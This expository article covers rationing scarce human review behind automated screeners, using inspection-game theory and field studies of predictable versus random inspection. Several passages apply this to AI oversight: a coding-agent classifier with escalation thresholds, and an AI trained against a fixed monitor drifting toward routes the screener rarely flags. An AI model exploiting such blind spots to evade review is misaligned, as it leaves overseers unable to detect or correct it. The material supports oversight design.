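# Allocating scarce human review when an automated screener decides what gets escalated

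## How an automated screener rations human review

In automated screening for human review, software examines every case an organisation receives and people examine only a small selection. Tax agencies, nuclear inspectorates and companies that run AI systems use versions of it because they have far more cases than their trained staff can examine. The people, firms, states or AI systems under scrutiny may gain by breaking a rule and may learn how the selection works, so a scheme that performed well on last year's cases can perform badly on next year's.

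The theory of inspection games is older than automated screening software. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, trace the first phase of this work to studies of a nuclear test ban in the 1960s. Later applications include tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, with no advance hint of which period looks suspicious. An automated screener gives such a hint for every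 case, but the inspected party can study the screener too.

### The sequence of roles

The overseer, the organisation that runs the scheme, first decides how cases will reach people for review. The subject, which can be a person, a firm, a state or an AI system, then either follows the rule or violates it. This act produces a case, such as a tax return or video footage. The screener, an automated system, scores every case and flags those above a threshold. Escalation sends a case to a reviewer, a human who examines it and gives a verdict. If the reviewer confirms a violation, a consequence follows, such as a fine, a repayment or a blocked action.

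Audits deter lying only if the penalty is large enough. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US cash benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can audit only a fraction of applicants, and an applicant who considers lying weighs the payment against the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit. Das and colleagues assume the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who expects an audit has a reason to lie. With a smaller penalty, some applicants could gain by lying even if the agency audited everyone. The paper also gives a reason to keep people involved in these decisions, which is that an AI ruling on benefit claims by itself might cut off thousands of eligible claimants on mere suspicion of fraud.

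Three settings show the range.

- **Safeguards cameras.** Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, review surveillance video from nuclear installations, and an AI tool can cut the events they must check by hand from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).
- **Tax returns.** At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), most AI tools for compliance and fraud produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office that serves Congress.
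- **Coding agents.** These are AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer; in the design that the AI company Anthropic sets out in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier blocks dangerous commands and hands the session to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

Reviewers are scarce in all of them. The IRS processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal 2025. It closed 497,621 audits that year, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual data book. That is about one audit for every 545 filings, but the ratio is only an order of magnitude because an audit often concerns a return from an earlier year. Staff cuts can make a screener useless. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might stop using a model that ranks returns for audit because it might no longer have the people to do the audits.

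The usual argument for rationing is that when a fixed number of reviewers check everything equally, they check each item less carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this argument to the actions of software agents. The author had measured neither reviewers' time nor the defects they missed, and calls the benefit a design claim. The claim is plausible, but it depends on the screener directing reviewers to the right actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that limit, the operator must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

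### A worked example

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 cases a week, of which 50 are violations. Its screener flags 150 cases, and 40 of those are violations. Its staff can review 200 cases a week. They review all 150 flagged cases, which leaves 50 reviews for the other 9,850 cases, including the 10 violations the screener missed.

| | Cases | Violations | Lawful cases | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
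| Flagged | 150 | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Unflagged | 9,850 | 10 | 9,840 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | 200 |

Recall, the share of violations that the screener flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40 out of 150, or 27%. The other 110 flags are false positives, lawful cases that each use up a review. They make up only 1.1% of the 9,950 lawful cases but outnumber the correct flags by almost three to one. When violations are rare, even a small error rate on lawful cases produces a large part of the queue, because there are so many more lawful cases, here 199 for every violation.

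Lowering the threshold would catch more violations but also flag more lawful cases. Anthropic's figures for its two-stage classifier illustrate this tradeoff. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined whatever the first flagged. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4% on 10,000 real commands, while misses rose to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Because that second sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the organisation in the example used a screener with the first stage's 8.5% false positive rate, it would face about 846 false flags a week, more than four times what its staff can read. The size of the review team therefore limits the screener's recall.

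Reviewer accuracy is the share of violations put before reviewers that they recognise. The example sets it at 100% for simplicity. At 90%, the reviewers would confirm 36 of the 40 flagged violations and miss four. Real figures can be far lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among routine permission requests, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had to approve every command in turn, so the result is weak evidence about how a specialist with a short queue of suspicious cases would perform, but it does make perfect accuracy a poor default assumption. Experienced people take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who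 supervise coding agents, some of whom treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Random review is human review of unflagged cases chosen at random. Its rate, written ρ, is the probability that any given unflagged case is chosen, here 50 out of 9,850, or 0.51%. A manager under pressure would be tempted to drop random review because it finds so few violations. A review of a flagged case finds a violation 27% of the time and a random review about 0.1% of the time, so the 50 random reviews done each week find one violation roughly every 20 weeks.

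Detection probability is the chance that a violation reaches a reviewer and is recognised. With perfect reviewers, it averages just over 80% across the 50 violations in the example. That average combines violations the screener flags, which are certain to reach a reviewer, with those it does not flag, which each have a 0.51% chance. Recall therefore describes the present mix of violations and matters little to a subject who can choose which kind to commit.

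Commitment means that the overseer binds itself to review rates before subjects act. An organisation that announces 50 random reviews a week has committed only if it cannot quietly skip the draw in a busy week. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better than one who cannot.

### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

Ordinary classification assumes that the classifier doesn't change the cases it sorts, as with a program that sorts photographs of birds. The field of strategic classification drops that assumption and studies people who alter their features to get a better result. Performative prediction is broader and covers any prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) includes credit scoring and crime forecasts among its examples, the latter because forecasts direct police patrols, which may deter crime. If θ stands for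 a model's settings, then D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once the model is in use. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the developer chose θ using earlier cases, so θ is most likely no longer the best choice for D(θ).

When people adapt to a screener, how much accuracy it loses depends on what it measures. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that cause an outcome from features that are only correlated with it. People who change a causal feature can improve the outcome itself, but changing a correlated feature alters the relationship to the outcome that the classifier relied on. A screener can likewise rely on features that a violation requires or on features that past violators happened to share.

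Developers commonly respond to shifting data by retraining the model on newer cases. That requires verdicts on those cases, but screening produces verdicts mostly on cases the screener flags. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, has been known since at least 1983. If only patients with a suspicious first test get the definitive test, estimates of the first test's accuracy will be wrong because nobody learns which of the other patients were ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces both ideas. D’Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty for evaluation in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

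In the worked example, an overseer without random review would get 150 verdicts a week, 40 of them confirmed violations. Those verdicts give the exact precision but leave the recall unknown. With the same 150 verdicts, recall would be 80% if the screener had missed ten violations and 4% if it had missed 1,000. Inspection theory has a similar problem. Many of its models assume that the inspector learns after each period whether a violation took place, but von Stengel doubts that an inspector who did not inspect could know. In his own model, this ignorance is harmless because the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations have gone unnoticed. That result rests on his assumptions, including that an inspection always catches a violation in progress.

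The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, stratified by type of taxpayer, to estimate noncompliance across the whole population, while the agency's operational audits target returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports the standing objections that random audits burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong and pass over areas where the agency already knows that people underpay. Both objections have merit, but an overseer who drops random audits because of them gives up the only verdicts that do not depend on the screener's choices.

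Shifting cases and missing verdicts do more damage together than either does alone. Suppose the subjects behind 20 of the 40 flagged violations learn what the screener looks for, and either stop violating or continue in a form that draws no flag. Either way, the screener flags 130 cases the following week and reviewers confirm 20 violations. If the subjects have stopped, 30 violations remain, 10 of them unflagged, and recall is 67%. If they have continued, all 50 remain, 30 of them unflagged, and recall is 40%. The flagged cases look the same in both scenarios, and a manager could report the drop in confirmed violations as a success. Random review of unflagged cases can distinguish the two, but slowly. The 70 reviews then left over for it would find an average of 0.07 violations a week if the subjects had stopped and 0.21 if they had continued.

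Anyone who designs or judges such a scheme therefore has to work out what a subject who knows the rule will do, and what the overseer can still guarantee when subjects act on that knowledge.

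## Working out how subjects respond to the screening rule

The simplest inspection game has one inspector, one subject and no screener. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish such games from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. Here the inspector represents the overseer and its reviewers, and an inspection represents one human review.

### One inspector and one subject

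The subject decides whether to violate, and the inspector decides whether to inspect without knowing what the subject has done. An undetected violation brings the subject a gain of g, a detected one brings a loss of L, and compliance brings zero. L is a net figure, so a thief who keeps 5 stolen points but pays a fine of 25 has an L of 20. If p is the detection probability, a violation is worth (1 − p)g − pL to the subject on average. That is zero or less when

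p ≥ g/(g + L).

This is the deterrence condition. If the loss equals the gain, violations bring no net gain on average once the inspector detects half of them. If the loss is four times the gain, detecting one in five is enough. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. In that case, p is below 1 because an inspection can miss a violation.

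An inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a violation is worth v, where v > c. Assume for now that an inspection always detects a violation if there is one. If the subject violates with probability q, an inspection is worth qv − c on average, so inspecting is worthwhile only when q is above c/v.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the subject complies and every inspection wastes c, so the inspector does better to stop. The subject then does better to violate, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, both act at random. The inspector inspects with probability g/(g + L), which leaves the subject indifferent between violating and complying. The subject violates with probability c/v, which leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting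 and not inspecting.

Few people decide at random whether to cheat on a tax return. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, instead interpret the probabilities as shares of a population. With thousands of subjects, c/v is the proportion who violate the rule. If a review costs a tenth of what a catch is worth, one subject in ten breaks the rule at equilibrium, however severe the punishment.

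### Why heavier penalties can leave violations unchanged

The subject's loss L does not appear in c/v, so a heavier penalty lowers the equilibrium inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged. Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about criminals and police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. At first, a heavier penalty deters some people from crime. Inspections then find less, so the police cut back until the lower risk of detection cancels the effect of the heavier penalty. To reduce crime, Tsebelis recommends changing the payoffs of the police, which here means lowering c or raising v.

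The paradox depends on who receives the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, the transport association keeps the fines. With a fare f, a fine b and a cost e for each check, the equilibrium inspection rate is f/b and the share of passengers who travel without paying is e/b. A higher fine reduces both, because it also makes catching someone worth more to the inspector. The paradox applies to penalties that hurt the subject without benefiting the inspector, such as a prison sentence or a ban.

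The calculation should also include the harm of reviewing innocent subjects. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of equilibrium for an AI system that answers questions and an AI auditor that decides whether to check the answers. In the notation used here, the auditor also loses an amount f when it checks a sound answer, and the equilibrium violation rate becomes (c + f)/(v + f). With c = 5 and v = 10, an f of 5 raises the rate from 50% to 67%.

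Critics have attacked both the payoffs and the idea of equilibrium. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split Tsebelis's payoffs into components, used empirical studies to set their values, and found that severity may affect offending after all.

Ishikawa and Fontanari replaced fully rational players with people who copy more successful peers. In an infinite population, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies on each side, and imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. In their simulations, crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or only slightly above the gain from crime than when they were in between.

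The same simulations gave a less reassuring result when inspectors were very rare. The penalty and the gain no longer mattered, and the outcome depended on whether the initial crime rate was above or below c/v. If it was below, everyone ended up a criminal, probably because inspectors who found little crime copied colleagues who had stopped inspecting, until no active inspectors were left to copy. Screening schemes also have few reviewers per subject, but the model does not apply to them directly because an overseer normally sets the reviewers' workload. It still shows the danger of basing review effort on recent catches.

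### Laboratory tests

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the paradox on 196 people in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and for 30 rounds the computer put them into random groups with two of each. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 for a catch. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between sessions.

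With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, under both punishments, while the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises. In the experiment, the heavier punishment reduced both inspections and theft. Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, had already estimated both effects. Theft fell by about 21 percentage points, where the theory predicts no change, and inspections fell by about 15 points, where it predicts a fall of 63.

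Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Their data suggest a more specific explanation, that the inspectors adjusted too little when the punishment changed. Under the heavier punishment, they inspected more often than the break-even rate of 20%, so theft lost money on average and the thieves were right to cut back. Under the lighter punishment, they inspected less often than the break-even rate of 83%, so theft was profitable. Given the inspections they faced, the potential thieves behaved roughly as the deterrence condition implies.

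Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the remedy that Tsebelis proposed by giving inspectors larger rewards in an experiment with 200 subjects. Crime fell, as c/v implies, but inspections rose, although in equilibrium they should have stayed the same. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses, oddly, encourage them. Both predictions follow if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because a fine then makes catching a violator worth more, while a bonus makes it expensive to inspect someone who has complied. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

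The heavier punishment in Leipzig was only €2.50 and the participants were students, so the percentages are weak evidence of how firms or tax evaders behave. Field studies have found mixed results on whether severity matters. The experiments do show the paradox's weak point, which is that it depends on an inspector who reduces inspections as violations fall. If a budget fixes the number of reviews, heavier penalties should deter violations as usual, until someone cuts the budget because reviews find so few of them.

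### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

An inspector can escape the equilibrium by committing to a strategy in advance. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector do this by announcing a random strategy. The other side cannot openly threaten to break the rules because it has already promised to comply. This arrangement became known as inspector leadership, and in 1991 Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir extended it to games of incomplete information, in which a player does not know everything about the other's situation.

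Suppose the inspector announces an inspection rate slightly above g/(g + L) and the subject believes it. A violation then loses money on average, so the subject complies. The violation rate drops from c/v to zero, although the inspection rate has hardly changed. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in games with many periods. An inspector who can commit uses the same random schedule as one who cannot, but the subject now complies as long as any inspections remain.

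The payoffs of the Leipzig experiment show how much the overseer gains from commitment. If the heavier punishment applies and the overseer bears the victims' losses of 10 points per theft, half of the subjects steal in each round without commitment. This costs the overseer 5 points per subject, while inspections on average just recover their own cost. With a binding inspection rate of 20%, or slightly more, nobody steals, and the overseer spends 5 points on inspecting one subject in five, or 1 point per subject. Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful again, because they let the overseer prevent violations with fewer inspections.

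Avenhaus applies leadership to false alarms. In this version inspections are free, but some of them wrongly accuse a state that has complied, which hurts both sides. Without commitment, full compliance cannot be an equilibrium, because inspecting a compliant state can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would rather not inspect. An inspector who leads announces how readily it will raise the alarm. Its best choice is the lowest false alarm rate at which the state gains nothing by violating, and the state then complies. An overseer setting a screener's threshold faces a similar choice.

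Commitment is hard to sustain because the overseer must keep doing inspections that find nothing. Once everyone complies, each review loses c, and a manager who judges reviewers by their catches will want to do fewer. Subjects who expect that will not believe the announcement. The overseer also needs to estimate g and L. If it underestimates the gain, it will announce a rate that leaves violations profitable.

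Checking that the inspections take place is a separate problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires an agent to do the monitoring and sees only how many offenders the agent detects.

An agent paid per catch could catch five violators by checking half of a population that contains ten, or a tenth of a population that contains fifty. The agent will choose the second because it takes less work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows that when several levels of monitoring produce the same number of catches, the authority can obtain only the lowest of them. A heavier punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain. A commitment therefore has to specify the number of reviews and how staff select them, in a form that outsiders can check.

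### Adding the screener

In a screening scheme, the detection probability depends on how the subject commits the violation. Call each way of doing so a route. Let t be the screener's recall on one route and s the reviewers' accuracy. With probability t the screener flags the violation and a reviewer sees it. With probability 1 − t it does not, and the case reaches a reviewer only if the random draw selects it, which happens with probability ρ. In both cases the reviewer recognises the violation with probability s. The detection probability is therefore

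p = s[t + (1 − t)ρ].

The formula assumes that staff review every flagged case and are equally accurate on flagged and random cases. The second assumption is probably generous, since reviewers know that something may be wrong with a flagged case.

Rearranging the deterrence condition as L/g ≥ (1 − p)/p gives the smallest penalty that deters. The table shows this minimum for the running example, where ρ is 0.51% and s is 1.

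| Recall on the route (t) | Detection probability | Smallest L/g that deters | Smallest L/g without random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.6 | 9 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 66 | 99 |
| 0% | 0.51% | 196 | No penalty is enough |

At the screener's average recall of 80%, a loss worth a quarter of the gain is enough to deter a subject, and random review adds almost nothing. If a subject finds a route with t = 0, only random review can catch them, with probability sρ, and the loss must be at least 196 times the gain. This ratio rises to 218 if reviewers are 90% accurate, and it would be about 1,450 at the 13.6% accuracy that Anthropic measured among its paid testers.

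Without random review, a deterministic rule lets subjects misbehave with no risk of review wherever t = 0, and no penalty can deter them there. The rule also treats identical cases the same way, so any fully specified case is either certain to be flagged or certain not to be. An average recall of 80% therefore protects the overseer only while subjects cannot tell which cases will be flagged.

More random review would lower the required penalty. But if L is four times g, as under the heavier punishment in Leipzig, deterrence on the unflagged route requires ρ = 20%, or 1,970 random reviews a week, and the organisation in the example can do only 200 reviews in total. It could also try to raise t on the weak route, divide its reviews differently among categories of case, or make the route harder to use.

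### Who departs from the assumptions

The calculation so far assumes that changing route does not reduce the subject's payoff. If it leaves the subject worse off by k, whether or not anyone detects the violation, the deterrence condition becomes p ≥ (g − k)/(g + L). On the unflagged route in the example, a k of half the gain cuts the required L/g from 196 to 97.5, and a k of nine-tenths cuts it to 18.7. If k is as large as g, the subject gains nothing from the route even without random review. The value of k is highest where the screener relies on features that the violation requires, since avoiding them means giving up some or all of the gain.

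Not everyone weighs gains against losses in this way. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, participants could steal from one another under varying penalties and detection risks.

 

Participants stole more as deterrence increased, except where it was very strong. *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* attributes this to differences between participants: selfish ones stole less as deterrence increased, as the theory predicts, while fair-minded ones stole more. Weak random review of a mostly honest population might therefore do some harm, although the subjects an overseer worries about most are likely to be the selfish ones. Khadjavi (2014), in *Deterrence Works for Criminals*, ran a stealing experiment in a German prison and found that prisoners also responded to the threat of punishment, as the theory predicts.

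Subjects also need time to find their best response. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted a learning model to the Leipzig data and found that people learned slowly. A new screener may therefore perform well until subjects adapt. Some violations involve no decision, as when a passenger leaves a monthly ticket at home. Avenhaus reports that adding such mistakes to the Munich model does not change its results much.

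The model applies even if an AI system does not reason about penalties. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. A system trained against a fixed monitor could therefore drift towards a route with low t without anything like a plan.

Assuming that subjects know the rule is a stronger assumption than assuming that they are rational. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested it with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. That person knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the detection probability, which another member had set between 25% and 85%. Under the deterrence condition, the highest sanction makes taking the money unprofitable once the detection probability reaches 44%, while the lowest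 would require 94%, which is above the 85% maximum.

When people rather than a computer chose the sanction, enforcers combined higher sanctions with higher detection probabilities, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument would suggest. Potential takers, however, expected about the same risk of detection on average at every sanction. An overseer who doubles ρ without announcing it may therefore catch more violations but deter none, so what to announce is a separate design decision.

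Other subjects can tell when an inspection is coming. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although in equilibrium the fines should have covered the expense. According to Avenhaus, the inspection rate was close to the theoretical optimum. Part of the explanation was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked, so the people most inclined to violate faced a lower inspection rate than the average.

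The last assumption is that the overseer can impose whatever penalty the formula requires. A ratio of 196 means a loss of $196,000 for a violation that gains $1,000, which many subjects could not pay and many courts would not order. Reviewers may also hesitate to punish when the penalty is heavy. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found that participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. In the formula, this means that s falls as L rises, which cancels part of the heavier penalty's effect.

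Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, report a conflicting result for judges. In their experiment, the quality of the evidence affected judges' decisions to punish, but the size of the sanction did not. Potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the level of the sanction. If that holds outside the laboratory, an overseer cannot make up for a detection probability of 0.51% by imposing a huge penalty.

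For an AI system, the penalty is usually a training update rather than a fine. In the example, reviewers would detect one in 197 violations on the unflagged route, so one corrective update would have to outweigh whatever the system gained from the other 196.

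## Field evidence on predictable and unpredictable inspection

In the models, subjects move their violations to wherever detection is least likely, if they know where that is and can move easily. Three field studies, on air pollution in the United States, drunk driving in India and illegal fish sales in Chile, measured how much real subjects did this when they could predict inspections. Three others, on factories, workplaces and water pollution, support sending inspectors where a regulator expects the most violations, though this can also make inspections easier to predict.

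### A published schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from more than 1,200 monitoring sites to decide whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the small airborne particles in smoke and exhaust. To save money, many sites sample the air only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before each year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to study pollution on the other five days.

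Particle pollution near 1,193 of these sites averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause, because hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near some 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the same schedule but have no legal limit attached. The gap near a site disappeared when the site shut down.

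The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of failing. Failure brings stricter rules for factories and can block federal approval of highway projects. The gap was over 7% after a month in which a county's pollution exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. If ground-level pollution moved in step with the satellite measure, a 7% gap would make the monitored days understate average pollution by almost 6%.

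Local governments seem to be partly responsible. On polluted days they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap.

None of the sites had a random schedule, so the study cannot show how much randomness would help, but it suggests that more frequent sampling would help. At sites where monitors ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou detected a response at the sites in this group that were far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that sampling cost about $41,000 per site each year if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day.

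### Varying the time and place

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, police almost never checked drivers for alcohol before 2010. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment there with 223 police stations, including 76 controls. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly chose 75 stations to hold all their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week as far as possible. Another 72 rotated their checkpoints among the three places on random days. Stations in both groups had orders to hold one to three checkpoints a week.

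Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% over the campaign and the following 90 days. Fixed checkpoints reduced them by about 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two groups was significant. The evidence on deaths is weaker. They fell by 36% with rotating checkpoints and about 22% with fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with 17% fewer accidents and 25% fewer deaths, but those are the averages for both groups together.)

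At the fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked. But accident reports, which covered every road in the area, including those without checkpoints, showed little improvement. A police chief who had only the checkpoint counts might have concluded that drunk driving was in decline.

The experiment has two main limitations. Police held only about 63% of the planned checkpoints, and rotation both made the checkpoints harder to predict and covered three roads instead of one, so a rotation with published dates might have achieved part of the effect.

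An experiment in Chile better isolates the effect of predictability. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency during the September 2015 ban on selling hake, an overfished species. A vendor who broke the ban risked losing the fish and paying a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors travel in groups, called circuits, between street markets on set days of the week. The agency inspected 39 circuits on a regular weekly schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random, without changing the number of visits per week.

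Trained shoppers measured the effect by posing as customers and trying to buy hake. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points compared with circuits that had no inspections. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two schedules was significant (p = 0.036). Sales also fell steeply in the uninspected markets, so these reductions are on top of that decline. The figures cover a single month and show only whether a stall had hake to sell, because asking about quantities would have raised suspicion. Unpredictable visits also cost the agency more, since inspectors had to be on call for longer.

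The same experiment varied how often inspectors came. One visit a week reduced sales by 16 points, and two visits reduced them by only 7. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning the inspections' weaknesses sooner when they saw more of them. The difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.28), so it is a poor reason to inspect less.

### What subjects did instead

When a US monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what had been its sampling days and stayed about the same on other days. Nearby polluters had therefore mostly been cutting back briefly on sampling days, not shifting their pollution to unmonitored ones. This cost some industries less than others. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at roughly 60% of capacity, were more likely to have large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and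 changing their output for one day is expensive. In the notation of the previous section, the switching cost k is low for wood-product manufacturers and high for coal power plants.

In Rajasthan, the researchers looked for displaced drivers by having police hold one last checkpoint at the second-best place in every area. Compared with control areas, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where they had stayed on the best road, although the 32% difference is not statistically significant. Drivers had apparently not just moved to the second-best road. A learning model that Banerjee and colleagues fitted to the data suggests that drivers who met police on the best road also became wary of the second-best but soon tried the third. The last checkpoints did not cover the third road, so this explanation depends on the model.

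Chilean vendors changed where, when and how they sold hake. A given vendor was more likely to offer it at markets and on weekdays without inspections, but the agency chose which markets to visit, so this comparison is not randomised. Some vendors hid the fish. Others put it on ice and said they had bought it before the ban, because inspectors tended to be lenient about frozen hake even though the ban covered it. Many of these vendors admitted to shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these methods. Random timing offers little protection against them, because the inspector is already at the stall and either fails to find the violation or lets it pass.

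Unpredictable inspections also don't always have to be spread evenly. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a regulator with too few inspectors to deter sales in two markets does better in the long run by concentrating on one. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation of drivers who already knew the police strategy, the best campaign put 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road and 10% on the other two, and it reduced drunk driving by 97%. Without any checkpoints on those two roads, drivers would have moved there. Such a small share is enough only because the model assigns an enormous penalty to meeting the police, and the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the estimate. An overseer with weaker penalties would have to put a larger share of its reviews on the less popular routes.

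### The case for targeting

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits chosen at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. In the paper's simulation, the inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

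The 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, helps to explain why. The extra visits more than doubled a plant's chance of a citation, but the regulator identified no more of the extreme polluters, which bore most of the costs of regulation. An ordinary violator was therefore more likely to be caught but still expected to lose little if caught, so under the deterrence condition the extra visits would change little. The experiment is weak evidence against random inspection where detection has real consequences.

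The regulator still had poor information about pollution, which suggests that better data would make targeting more effective. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of air pollution monitors in China, supports this. Real-time monitoring led officials to act against local firms more often and to choose their targets better, and total pollution fell.

US workplace safety offers a cleaner estimate of what one inspection achieves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One OSHA programme allocated some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this randomisation to estimate that an inspection led to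 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many, and is simpler because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

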